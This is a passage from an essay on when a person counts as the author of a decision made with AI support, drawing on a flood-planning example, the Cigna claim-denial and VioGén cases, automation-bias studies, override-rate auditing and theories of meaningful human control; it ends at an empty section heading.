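Explanations of why the AI's choice is better than a particular rival seem well suited to a criterion about B's advantages over A, C and D. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), one group given such explanations got better over time at choosing before they received any help. But when people rejected the AI's choice, they were more likely to pick a rival if the explanation had shown it. They picked randomly selected rivals about as often as carefully chosen ones. A page headed "Why B rather than D" could therefore make D more attractive just by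 mentioning it.

### Changing one fact

Asking the official whether B would still be best if one fact about the plans changed is a better test than asking her to explain her choice. Suppose B protects 80 homes, D 70, A 55 and C 40, all at the same cost, and she chose B to protect as many homes as possible.

| What the examiner changes | Best plan now |
|---|---|
| The basin would protect only 45 homes | D |
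| New drains would protect 15 more homes than expected | D |
| The river wall would protect 20 more homes than expected | B |
| The basin moves a kilometre upstream but protects the same homes | B |

These questions are easy because they give the number of homes. In a harder version, she would learn only that the soil at the basin site lets water through, or that the eastern district's drains are newer than the map shows. She would then have to work out how this affects each plan. She should answer without the AI, and the system's page of reasons should not already discuss the change.

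Some of the changes must make no difference to the choice, because otherwise an official could get full marks by saying every time that B was no longer best. If there are ten changes and five should alter the choice, someone guessing at random would get at least eight right about 5.5 per cent of the time, and at least nine right about 1 per cent of the time.

When the answer depends on her priorities, nobody else can mark it as simply right or wrong. If the examiner tells her that the basin would leave the hospital cut off during a flood, she could reasonably keep B or drop it. She should write down her priorities beforehand so that the examiner can check whether her answer fits them.

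Asking how someone would decide if the facts were different is also fairer to experts who know more than they can say. An experienced fire chief may sense that a floor is about to give way and order her crew out without being able to explain why. She would do badly if asked for her reasons in her own words, but if she can tell which changes to the building would have led her to keep the crew inside, she has a grasp of what mattered.

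The examiner can also ask what evidence would make the official give up plan B. Someone who understands the plan can name specific evidence, such as a soil survey showing that the basin wall would not hold, and explain why it matters. An answer like "if it turned out not to be the best plan" doesn't show understanding, because anyone could say it about any decision.

The examiner can also ask the official for the strongest case for a plan she rejected. A good answer for the river wall might be that it keeps the shops open, takes no farmland and still works if the heaviest rain falls downstream of the basin. An official who can only praise B doesn't understand why it is better than A. Since mentioning a rival plan can make it more attractive, the examiner should record her choice before asking and ask about all three rejected plans.

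She could pass all of these tests without having made the decision. A consultant who had studied the file would pass, and so might the former hydraulic engineer who approved B without opening the file, if she worked out the answers during the examination. A pass is better evidence if the examiner asks the questions just before she approves the plan, because she then understands the rationale when she needs to. Even so, she might understand the case for B and approve it only because the system recommended it.

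### Oral examinations

A teacher who suspects that a student did not write an essay can ask similar questions in an oral examination, such as why the essay dismisses an objection or what would happen to its conclusion if one of its sources were wrong. A student who handed in an AI's essay without reading it will struggle. One who studied it the night before may do well, while a nervous student who wrote every word may do badly.

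This method works better for decisions than for essays. A student who thoroughly understands someone else's essay still hasn't written it. But if the official thoroughly understands the system's case for the basin and approves B for those reasons, the choice is hers, even though she wrote none of the case.

The timing of the test matters, because an official could learn the case for a plan only after approving it. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment in which students received eight AI suggestions about their writing. One group of 65 had to accept or reject each suggestion and briefly justify each decision as they made it, while another 65 only had to accept or reject. Both procedures prevent students from accepting the whole batch with one click. But participants in the choice blindness experiments easily gave brief justifications for choices they hadn't made, so it might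 be more revealing to ask each student what change to a suggestion would have reversed their decision.

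## Whether the human could have stopped it

An official may understand exactly why the system ranks plan B highest and still be unable to stop it. The effective-veto criterion requires that she could have stopped the plan.

### Rejecting a plan and replacing it

A formal veto is the authority to reject what the AI proposes. The flood official has one if the town's rules forbid digging the basin without her consent. Her veto is effective only if she is also in a position to use it. She has only a formal veto if the file reaches her four minutes before the deadline, lacks the soil survey, or is full of hydraulics she can't follow.

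The power to substitute another option is stronger than either kind of veto. An official who has it can turn down plan B and order plan A, or a plan of her own.

The difference matters because someone with only a veto can reject proposals but can't decide what they contain. Suppose again that the official ranks B first, then D, A and C, and thinks any of them is better than nothing. If she can substitute another plan, the town gets B. But if she has only a veto and the system submits C as its one proposal for the year, she will approve it, because rejecting it would leave the town unprotected until next year. Her veto works as it should, but the town still gets the plan she likes least. As with the single "go" button, she is the author only of the decision to go ahead.

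She would do better if the system had to keep submitting plans until she accepted one. She could then hold out for B, provided the town could tolerate the delay.

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants could reject every action on the screen but did so in under 2 per cent of decisions. The researchers suggest this was because rejecting everything could not get the drone out of trouble.

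Having to supply a replacement can also make people less willing to reject. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter corrections missed more of the AI's errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. If a town accepted the official's "no" only when she attached a worked-out alternative, she might likewise object less often and hold back some objections the town needed to hear.

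### What silence means

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of automation with ten levels, running from full human control to a computer that ignores the human. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

| The official's response to plan B | Level 5 | Level 6 |
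|---|---|---|
| She approves | The town digs the basin | The town digs the basin |
| She rejects | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| She has not replied by the deadline | Nothing happens | The town digs the basin |

The two levels differ only when she doesn't reply. This difference doesn't affect the rational operator in Douer and Meyer's calculation, but a real official may leave the plan unanswered because she likes it, is ill or never opened the file.

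Suppose she receives 100 proposals a year. She reads 40, rejects 4 of those and is content with the other 36, and she never opens the remaining 60. At level 6, the town carries out 96 proposals, and the record looks the same for the 36 she read as for the 60 she didn't. A proposal picked at random from the 96 would have a 37.5 per cent chance of being one she had read. At level 5, the town wouldn't carry out the 60 unopened proposals.

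That advantage disappears if the official clears the backlog by approving all 60 unread, because her approvals would then be no better as evidence than her silence. The level also doesn't specify how long she has to decide. A level 6 system that gave her a month and all the maps would leave her better able to stop a plan than a level 5 system that required an answer in ten seconds. Shneiderman (2020) argues for treating automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that a design can be high in both.

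### Whether an unused veto makes the decision hers

Letting something happen can be a decision. Under the US Constitution, a bill becomes law if the president neither signs it nor returns it within ten days, not counting Sundays, as long as Congress is in session. If a president reads a bill and dislikes it, but lets the ten days run out because a fight seems worse, the president has made a decision. Similarly, if the official studies plan B, prefers it and lets the deadline pass, it would be odd to say that she decided less than a colleague who clicked "approve".

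On the other hand, people don't author everything they fail to prevent. The official might have the authority to block the parks department's choice of benches, but if the benches never crossed her mind, she didn't choose them. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between *opting* and *drifting*. A person opts when she confronts a momentous choice and takes it up as her own, and drifts when she ends up somewhere through inertia or procedural momentum. Ji argues that AI systems can preserve the outward signs of opting, such as a failure to appeal, while people drift. Ji is writing about choices that shape a life, such as a career, but an official can also end up with a basin by drifting, because the file was at the bottom of the pile.

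Letting plan B through therefore seems to be a decision about plan B only if the official knew what her silence would do, considered rejecting the plan and could have rejected it. The last condition is consistent with the Frankfurt-style case, in which she authored the choice of B even though a hidden fallback would have built the basin anyway. Her approval sent the order to the contractor, and an approval can produce an outcome that would have happened without it. An unused veto, however, contributes to an outcome only if using it would have made a difference. Suppose that she has only a "reject" button and that, unknown to her, somebody has disconnected it. She weighs up the plan and decides not to press the button. She has decided not to object, but her silence did nothing to bring the basin about, because the digging would have started even if she had pressed it.

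Rejection can also be possible but the penalty so severe that few people would choose it. If the official would lose her job for sending back more than two plans a year, her failure to reject a third bad plan is weak evidence that she accepts it, even though her reject button works.

### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, turned down claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, called PXDX, checked each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. It flagged the mismatches, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this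 way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, reviewing all 300,000 claims would take about 100 hours. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the two months, roughly 40 hours of work at that speed. According to former employees, the doctors did not see patients' records. They had medical training and presumably could have declined to sign, but they lacked the time and information to make this veto effective.

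The company's documents are better evidence of who decided. In 2014, Cigna was paying for a nerve test regardless of the diagnosis. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, and Cigna added it. If the doctors then signed whatever denials the list produced, the people who approved the list had already decided those claims.

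Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for some routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. A former executive who helped design PXDX told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

Patients also had a kind of veto, because they could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5 per cent of them to do so. One who did, a doctor himself, waited seven months after a $350 blood test for an outside reviewer to rule that the test had been necessary. Paying the bill without appealing does not show that a patient agreed with the refusal.

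The case led to a congressional inquiry in May 2023. In a follow-up article, ProPublica quotes a letter from the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who was concerned that patients were paying for care their insurance should have covered. She cited another part of Cigna's business, where about 80 per cent of appeals against refusals to authorise treatment in advance succeeded. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician, rather than software, to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

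### VioGén's 95 per cent

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. An officer goes through a form with the woman, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level that helps determine how much protection she gets. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study that found officers kept the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases. Spanish officials gave the same figure in a New York Times report carried by The Star (2024). They may have been repeating the old study, so it isn't clear whether the rate has stayed the same.

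*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that studies the social effects of technology, concludes from the 95 per cent figure that the decision is being left to an algorithm. That may be true, but the figure doesn't establish it. About 8 per cent of the women whom VioGén scored as being at negligible risk reported further harm, as did about 14 per cent of those it scored as being at low risk. An officer who checked each of these scores carefully might therefore have had good reason to keep most of them.

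The officers also supply the answers VioGén uses to calculate the score. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger might mark more of the form's 39 items as present and then not need to change the score. Agreement with the score would then hide the officer's influence. AlgorithmWatch mentions only a power to raise the score, and if officers couldn't lower it, some of their agreement was compulsory.

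A judicial review examined the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed, and the New York Times found that VioGén had scored 55 of them as negligible or low risk. These figures don't show how many of those deaths a more sceptical officer could have foreseen.

Spain has since changed the system. After a March 2019 revision, the number of high-risk scores almost doubled. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) describes VioGén 2, which can no longer label a woman as facing no risk and requires police to enter more information about her. Agencies can also share information more easily, and some women will get personalised protection plans. These reforms may improve both the scores and the protection women receive, but they don't directly help an officer tell when a score is wrong.

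### Human oversight as a safeguard

Like Cigna and the users of VioGén, many organisations rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), the information scientist Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight. He writes that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the policies nevertheless give governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms. Vendors and agencies can then escape accountability by pointing to the human reviewer. Green would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the proposed kind of oversight works.

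Much of the evidence concerns automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. People can follow bad advice (errors of commission) or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (errors of omission). A veto helps only indirectly with omissions, because if the system never mentions that the basin would flood a farm, the official has no warning to act on.

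Estimates of how often people follow bad advice vary widely. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

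Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much smaller effect. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimates. The experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice at a rate of about 7 per cent, but the AI improved their performance overall. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, so counting only the reversals would miss this harm.

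*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of cases and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

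These figures aren't directly comparable. Rosbach and colleagues counted only correct judgments that bad advice overturned, while the mammogram figures also include mistakes the radiologists would have made without advice. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Still, the newer studies suggest that Green's first claim is too sweeping if it means people can never oversee an algorithm. They fit his proposal better, since the only way to find out whether a particular group of reviewers can oversee an algorithm is to test them.

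### Why the override rate is a poor test

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that the reviewer changes or rejects. It is easy to calculate from ordinary records, and researchers still use its complement, the agreement rate. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. But people should agree with an AI when it is right, so frequent agreement is not necessarily a sign of bias.

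Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and two reviewers each override 20. The first overrides only errors, so she catches 20 of the 50. The second picks 20 recommendations at random. Since one recommendation in twenty is wrong, he can expect to catch one error and reject 19 correct recommendations. A third reviewer, who tosses a coin to decide whether to override each recommendation, can expect to catch 25 errors and reject 475 correct recommendations.

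| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks only errors | 2% | 20 of 50 (40%) | 0 of 950 |
| Picks 20 at random | 2% | about 1 of 50 (2%) | about 19 of 950 (2%) |
| Tosses a coin | about 50% | about 25 of 50 (50%) | about 475 of 950 (50%) |

To compare the reviewers, one has to take the share of errors each one catches and subtract the share of correct recommendations each one rejects. The careful reviewer then scores 40 percentage points, while the colleague who picks at random and the coin-tosser both score 0. The override rate can't distinguish the careful reviewer from the colleague, and it makes the coin-tosser look the most independent of the three. The share of errors caught isn't enough on its own because the coin-tosser catches more than the careful reviewer.

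The override rate also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If an update cut the number of errors from 50 to 5, the careful reviewer would still catch 40 per cent of them, but her override rate would fall from 2 to 0.2 per cent. An auditor might accuse her of rubber-stamping even though she was reviewing as carefully as before.

Treating a low override rate as a sign of rubber-stamping also encourages reviewers to make pointless overrides. Green discusses official guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer routinely agrees with the system. A reviewer could avoid that label by changing a few recommendations at random. Green reports that overrides often make decisions worse, and they can do serious harm. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat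 system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

### Planting known errors

An auditor usually can't use ordinary records to calculate the share of errors that reviewers caught, because nobody knows which 50 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong. She can instead write recommendations that she knows to be wrong, mix them in with the ordinary cases and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports test screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

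For the flood-door applications, the auditor could change a house's recorded height above the river so that the system recommends refusing a house that floods every winter. She should also include recommendations she knows are right, to measure how often the reviewer rejects them. Beck and colleagues used both measures. They call accepting a wrong answer undercorrection and rejecting a right one overcorrection.

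The result depends heavily on which errors the auditor plants. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught 82 per cent of errors such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent when they had to understand the rules for reporting emissions to spot the error. An auditor who planted only swapped digits would conclude that reviewers caught about 80 per cent of errors. If half of the AI's real errors required knowledge of the rules and the rest were like swapped digits, the true figure would be about 56 per cent.

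The number of planted errors matters too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people miss more of an automated system's errors when it is consistently very accurate. Reviewers who meet an error in every third case may therefore become more alert than usual, and the check would overstate how well they normally catch errors. Planting only a few errors avoids this but makes the estimate less precise.

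Planted errors also create problems for the people involved. If the official accepts a false recommendation, somebody has to intercept it before a family is refused its flood doors. Each planted case takes time away from a real one, and staff may resent what looks like a trap. The auditor can tell staff that some cases are planted without saying which. This may make them more careful, which is useful if the checks continue but misleading if the auditor wants to know how they behaved before.

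Planting an error is harder when the choice is between a basin and a river wall, because there may be no correct answer. The auditor could falsify a fact, such as by writing that the basin protects 800 homes instead of 80. She could also ask for the official's priorities in writing and then submit a plan that conflicts with them, such as one that cuts off a hospital the official said must stay open.

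## Whether the outcome follows the person's reasons

The official could pass every earlier test and still not have chosen plan B for any reason of her own. She might have a working veto, know of other plans and be able to explain why the basin is better than the drains, yet sign because the system ranked B first. She would then fail the tracking criterion, which requires the outcome to change if her reasons change. To pass, the town would have to get the basin if she cared most about homes, but the river wall if she cared most about the shops in the centre.

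### Tracking and tracing

The criterion comes from a debate about weapons that select their own targets. Campaigners and governments wanted such weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", but had no detailed account of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control and also applies them to self-driving cars.

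The first condition, *tracking*, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan makes coffee during a Wimbledon final, comes back to see Federer serving for the match against Nadal, and switches off, sure that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. Federer does later win. The fan's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he doesn't know that Federer won, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

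A system can likewise give the right answer for an irrelevant reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A flood-planning system might rank basins first because most towns in its training data built them. That ranking might please an official who wants to protect homes, but the system would also recommend basins to an official who wants to protect shops.

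The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that other people may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Tracing fails if, for example, a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that they are answerable but overestimate the weapon. No single person then understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for it.

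Both conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They held that a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic may see a good reason to go out and help somebody in the street, but his phobia keeps him indoors.

Tracking correctly implies that the result didn't follow the reasons of the official who tossed a coin, since the coin would have fallen the same way whatever she cared about. Under tracing, she is still responsible for the result, because she knew that she was leaving the matter to chance and that people would hold her accountable for it.

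In the Frankfurt-style case, the outcome still follows the official's reasons, even though the hidden fallback would have built the basin if she had wanted the wall. Fischer and Ravizza imagine other circumstances only to find out how the process that actually operated tends to behave. The person doesn't need the power to bring those circumstances about. Here, that process was the official's afternoon with the plans and the order she then sent, and the fallback is a different process that never ran. If her priorities had been different, the process that did run would have led her to order a wall.

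This answer depends on being able to tell the two processes apart, which is easy when the fallback is a separate program. If a single program both forwards the official's choices and replaces any that differ from its own, one could argue that the replacing is part of the actual process, which then doesn't track her reasons.

### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, so a system can satisfy tracking by responding to the reasons of its designers or of legislators, even when it does not respond to its operator's. This makes sense for a self-driving car, which should follow the traffic rules even if its passenger disagrees with them. But if the flood system always finds the plan that the council's written policy favours, the outcome follows the council's reasons, and the official may have contributed only her signature. Anyone who uses tracking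 as a test of authorship must therefore first specify whose reasons the outcome has to follow.

Zeiser also notes that "reasons" can mean either the reasons that actually move someone or the reasons that are good no matter who holds them. If a town official has terrible priorities, a system that responds to good reasons might find the best plan for the town, but the plan wouldn't be hers. A system can also track bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has the weapon under control.

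Reasons can also leave a choice open, a problem that *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) discusses. If the official cares only about the number of homes protected, and B and D would each protect 80, her reasons don't favour either plan. If the system breaks the tie by picking B, she may be the author of the decision to build one of the two, but tracking gives no grounds for saying she chose B.

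### A system that predicts her choice

Suppose the system can predict exactly what the official would choose. Four flood plans arrive on Monday. The system predicts that after a week's thought she would pick the basin, and it orders the basin without asking her. If she had been inclined to pick the wall, it would have ordered the wall. She hears about the basin on Thursday and is delighted.

The outcome follows her reasons perfectly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) describes tracking as how far a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals, and bases control more on this alignment than on a causal link. That description doesn't require the official to do anything. Tracing needn't exclude the case either, since she may know how the system works and accept that the town will hold her responsible. Yet it would be odd to say she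 decided on Monday to build a basin.

A distinction in the economist Amartya Sen's "Liberty and Social Choice" (1983) explains what has gone wrong. A person may control an outcome by choosing it herself, or she may get what she would have chosen when someone else chooses. Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001) recounts Sen's example of an unconscious patient. The doctors withhold a treatment because they know the patient would have refused it, even though they think this reduces the chances of recovery. Sen thought this served the patient's liberty, and wrote that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate."

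Sen may well be right about liberty, but authorship is narrower. The patient got the preferred outcome, but the doctors made the decision that day. If the patient had left written instructions, it would be more natural to say that the patient had decided in advance and the doctors carried it out. Similarly, if the official had told the system last year to build whatever protects the most homes, she would be the author of that rule, and the basin would be an application of it. In the prediction case, she has given no such instruction.

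Pettit agrees with Sen, but adds that a person's preference must be satisfied because it is hers, and that if she had a different preference, it would have to be satisfied too. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Whether her preference is satisfied also shouldn't depend on anyone's favour. If the software company could replace the official's profile with another town's whenever it liked, her priorities would count only while the company was willing. These requirements exclude a crude system that always orders basins and happens to serve someone who likes them, but not an exact predictor that nobody can tamper with.

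Even if the official has lost nothing by not deciding, the official has still not decided. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), Sen points out that under standard economic theory, a shopper is no worse off when she loses every option except the one she would have bought. This is right only if having a choice has no value of its own.

Real systems also predict much less accurately than this one. They extrapolate from past behaviour, and the official's past decisions may be of little use in predicting her response to a plan that raises a question she has never faced. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) gives the example of a system with data showing that an artist used to like blue, which doesn't explain why she has reason to use blue in the work in front of her.

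The natural fix is to require that the outcome follow the official's reasons *because she weighed them*, either in this case or when she set a rule that covers it. Tracking then loses some of its appeal as a test, because comparing her priorities with the plan is no longer enough to apply it.

### Values that come with the tool

A more common problem is a tool that weighs things differently from its user without her noticing. Zeiser imagines Susan, a recruiter who values diversity, team spirit and a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. If she read every application herself, these judgements would make the decision hers. Instead she uses a tool that ranks the applicants, and she can't see exactly how it weighs experience against education. Zeiser's argument runs roughly like this:

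1. A decision is attributable to someone to the extent that it reflects her value judgements.
2. A tool that recommends an action has to assume an aim, a suitable means and a way of weighing costs.
3. If those assumptions strongly influence the outcome and Susan hasn't endorsed them, the decision reflects judgements that aren't hers.
4. The decision is therefore less hers than it would have been if she had understood and endorsed them.

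It doesn't help if the tool happens to share her values. Zeiser thinks she needs actual insight into what it treats as valuable.

The missing judgements may be hard to attribute to anyone else, such as the developer. Zeiser mentions a breast cancer tool that recommends treatments by predicting what doctors would decide, based on what doctors decided in the past. Those doctors weighed benefits against side effects for their own patients, not for the patient who now gets the recommendation. The developers collected these judgements but did not necessarily share them. Zeiser claims that decision support makes it *difficult* to find people to whom we can attribute the value judgements, and that attribution comes in degrees. This is a weaker claim than that the weighing belongs to nobody.

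He considers three remedies. The developers could reveal the tool's values so that users can endorse them, let users set the values themselves, or confine the tool to facts. Even a tool confined to facts would involve some value judgments, because somebody has to choose what to measure and which data to use. Letting users set the values seems best for the flood official, who could enter her own weights for homes, shops and farmland and see how the ranking changes.

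Zeiser's first premise would be too strong if it meant that any unendorsed value could deprive someone of authorship. Every flood engineer relies on safety margins that reflect someone else's view of acceptable risk, and Zeiser accepts that people can't avoid borrowing some such judgements. Authorship depends on how central the borrowed judgement is to the choice. An official can still choose a basin without ever having examined the safety margin for its wall, but most of the choice was made without her if she has never examined how homes were weighed against shops.

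### Reasons that form during the work

People often discover what they care about by looking at the options. Suppose the official first wants to protect as many homes as possible. The system proposes a basin that would protect 80 homes but flood a farm. She realizes she cares about the farm and has the system move the basin, which would now protect 74 homes. The final plan doesn't follow her original priority, yet it seems more her own than the first version did.

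Cao discusses this problem in art and writing made with generative AI, where a creator may abandon her first idea after seeing what the system produces. Tracking a fixed intention would miss what happened, so Cao proposes four conditions:

- *Diachronic reason formation*: the person's reasons can form and change as the work goes on.
- *Reflective uptake*: she evaluates those changes and accepts or rejects them, rather than passively absorbing them.
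- *Trajectory efficacy*: the new reasons alter what happens next.
- *Contestability and redirection*: she can reject the system's default direction and start one that it didn't offer.

The official meets all four if she asks herself whether the farm is worth six homes and then suggests a site that wasn't on the system's list. She doesn't need a polished argument. Cao allows for a creator who can say only that something is wrong, as long as that judgement shows consistently in what the creator rejects and revises.

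The third condition deals with reasons people invent afterwards. If the official approves the original basin and later says she had always worried about farmland, that worry made no difference to the plan.

Under simple tracking, a system could make the outcome follow someone's reasons by changing those reasons. Reflective uptake addresses this serious weakness. If a chatbot talks the official out of caring about the shops and then recommends B, the basin follows her reasons exactly. Fischer and Ravizza excluded brainwashing and strong nudging by requiring the process to be the person's own. Cao asks whether the person can question an influence and reject it, and doesn't object to influence as such, since teachers and peers also shape an artist's judgement. That seems right but is hard to check, because an official who has thought the matter through and one who has been worn down may both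 say that the shops matter less than they used to think.

Cao also describes a slower version, in which a system predicts what someone likes, offers her more of it and, when she accepts, learns to offer still more. An official who had approved three basins might then see few other kinds of plan.

Cao presents the four conditions as important for authorship but not as a complete account of it, and they aren't yet a measurement scale. They were also written for creative work, where changing one's mind halfway is usually harmless. But a public official who promised voters that she would put homes first may not be entitled to act on new reasons, even if those reasons are her own.

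### In control of someone else's standard

Walton, an independent researcher, argues that a person can satisfy both tracking and tracing and still not be an author. In his hiring case, the system follows the firm's stated reasons, and its behaviour can be traced to people who understand it. But nobody decided that the firm should look for "high performers" as the system defines them. Walton calls this standard the evaluative frame. He distinguishes control, which concerns how a person relates to the system's operation, from authorship, which concerns how she relates to the frame.

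A defender of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that tracking requires responsiveness to the *relevant moral* reasons. If the definition of a high performer carries old biases, the system isn't tracking those reasons, so it already fails the original conditions. Walton grants this and answers with a case in which the frame is sound. A system sorts support tickets by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition that no one disputes. The operator accepts the order without deciding how good a prediction must be before she acts on it. She has the right frame but has authored nothing, whereas the commander who launches the unlawful attack acts on ends that are his own, even though they are wrong.

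Walton locates authorship at five points: choosing the ends the system serves, setting the standards its outputs must meet, checking those outputs, deciding to act on them, and taking responsibility for the final form. People far from the eventual decision can settle the first two once, but the other three arise each time. A doctor who has an AI draft her clinical notes can pass the test of authorship at all five points, because she has adopted her profession's standards, compares each draft with what happened during the visit, and signs it.

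Zeiser thinks it would be enough for Susan to understand and endorse the tool's values. Walton thinks that being ready to endorse a standard is different from having set or adopted it. Somebody must at some point have recognised that there was a choice of values and made it. Walton's view better explains the case of the exact predictor. The official might understand the predictor's model of her priorities and endorse every line, but she would still not have made a decision about the basin.

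The vendor may have thought carefully about the label "high performer," but Walton doesn't think that is enough. He argues that choosing a label for a product in general is different from deciding that it suits this firm's hire for this role. This standard is demanding, but the flood official could meet it by spending an hour considering whether homes per dollar is the right measure for her town.

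His claim that all five points are necessary is harder to accept. Suppose she chooses the measure, compares the plans and picks B, but never checks the river records. She has been careless, and the town may blame her if the records are wrong, but the decision is still hers. Checking seems to matter more for accountability than for authorship, at least when she fails to check a fact rather than a priority.

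### Formal tests for agents and goals

Two definitions from AI research are similar enough to tracking to suggest ways of measuring it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects, and uses this definition to derive an algorithm that identifies agents from data.

Suppose a new survey shows that basins in the valley hold half as much water as previously thought. An official who wants to protect homes stops approving basins once she learns this. An official who signs whatever the system ranks first keeps signing, and if the town stops building basins, it is because the system's ranking changed. Unlike simple tracking, looking for the party that adapts also distinguishes the exact predictor from an official who decides for herself. When the predictor acts alone, it adapts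 to the survey, and the official whose choice it predicts takes no action.

But the official who signs everything would adapt to other changes. If signing began to endanger her job, she would stop. She is therefore an agent, but her choices don't aim at flood protection, so anyone applying the test needs to specify which goal is at issue.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how well a given goal predicts behaviour. In their example, a block of cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. They construct models of a cheese-seeking mouse at every level of competence, each as random as that level allows, and take the one that best predicts the real mouse. The score compares this model with a random guess:

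Goal-directedness = average log(probability the best model gave to the actual choice) − log(1/number of options)

With natural logarithms, the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

An auditor could score the official's yes-or-no decisions about flood doors against several possible goals. In this invented example she approves half the applications, and her mistakes are equally common in both directions:

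| Possible goal | Decisions that fit it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Give doors to the households at greatest risk | 80% | 0.19 |
| Agree with the system | 95% | 0.49 |
| Spend as little as possible | 50% | 0 |

The goal of agreeing with the system predicts her decisions best, which is some evidence of deference. This evidence is weak if the system is good at finding households at risk, because the first two goals then predict nearly the same decisions. Applications on which those two goals conflict are more informative.

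To apply the measure to a person working with an AI, the auditor would need a causal model of how the facts, the recommendation, the person's choice and the outcome affect one another. She would also have to list possible goals and decide whose choices to score. The measure can cover several decisions together, so she could score the official and the system as a unit, but a high score would show only that the pair protects households well, not which of them supplied the goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the method of Kenton and colleagues, unlike this measure, requires someone to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them, and that it gives only a yes-or-no answer. One choice between four flood plans would give either method very little evidence.

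The score is also misleading in two cases. An official who reliably did the worst thing for households would score as high as one who reliably did the best, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark the difference. Nobody can score above 0 on a goal that their choice can't affect, so the official with the hidden fallback would get 0 for flood protection, however carefully she chose the basin.

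### Whom people blame when tracking fails

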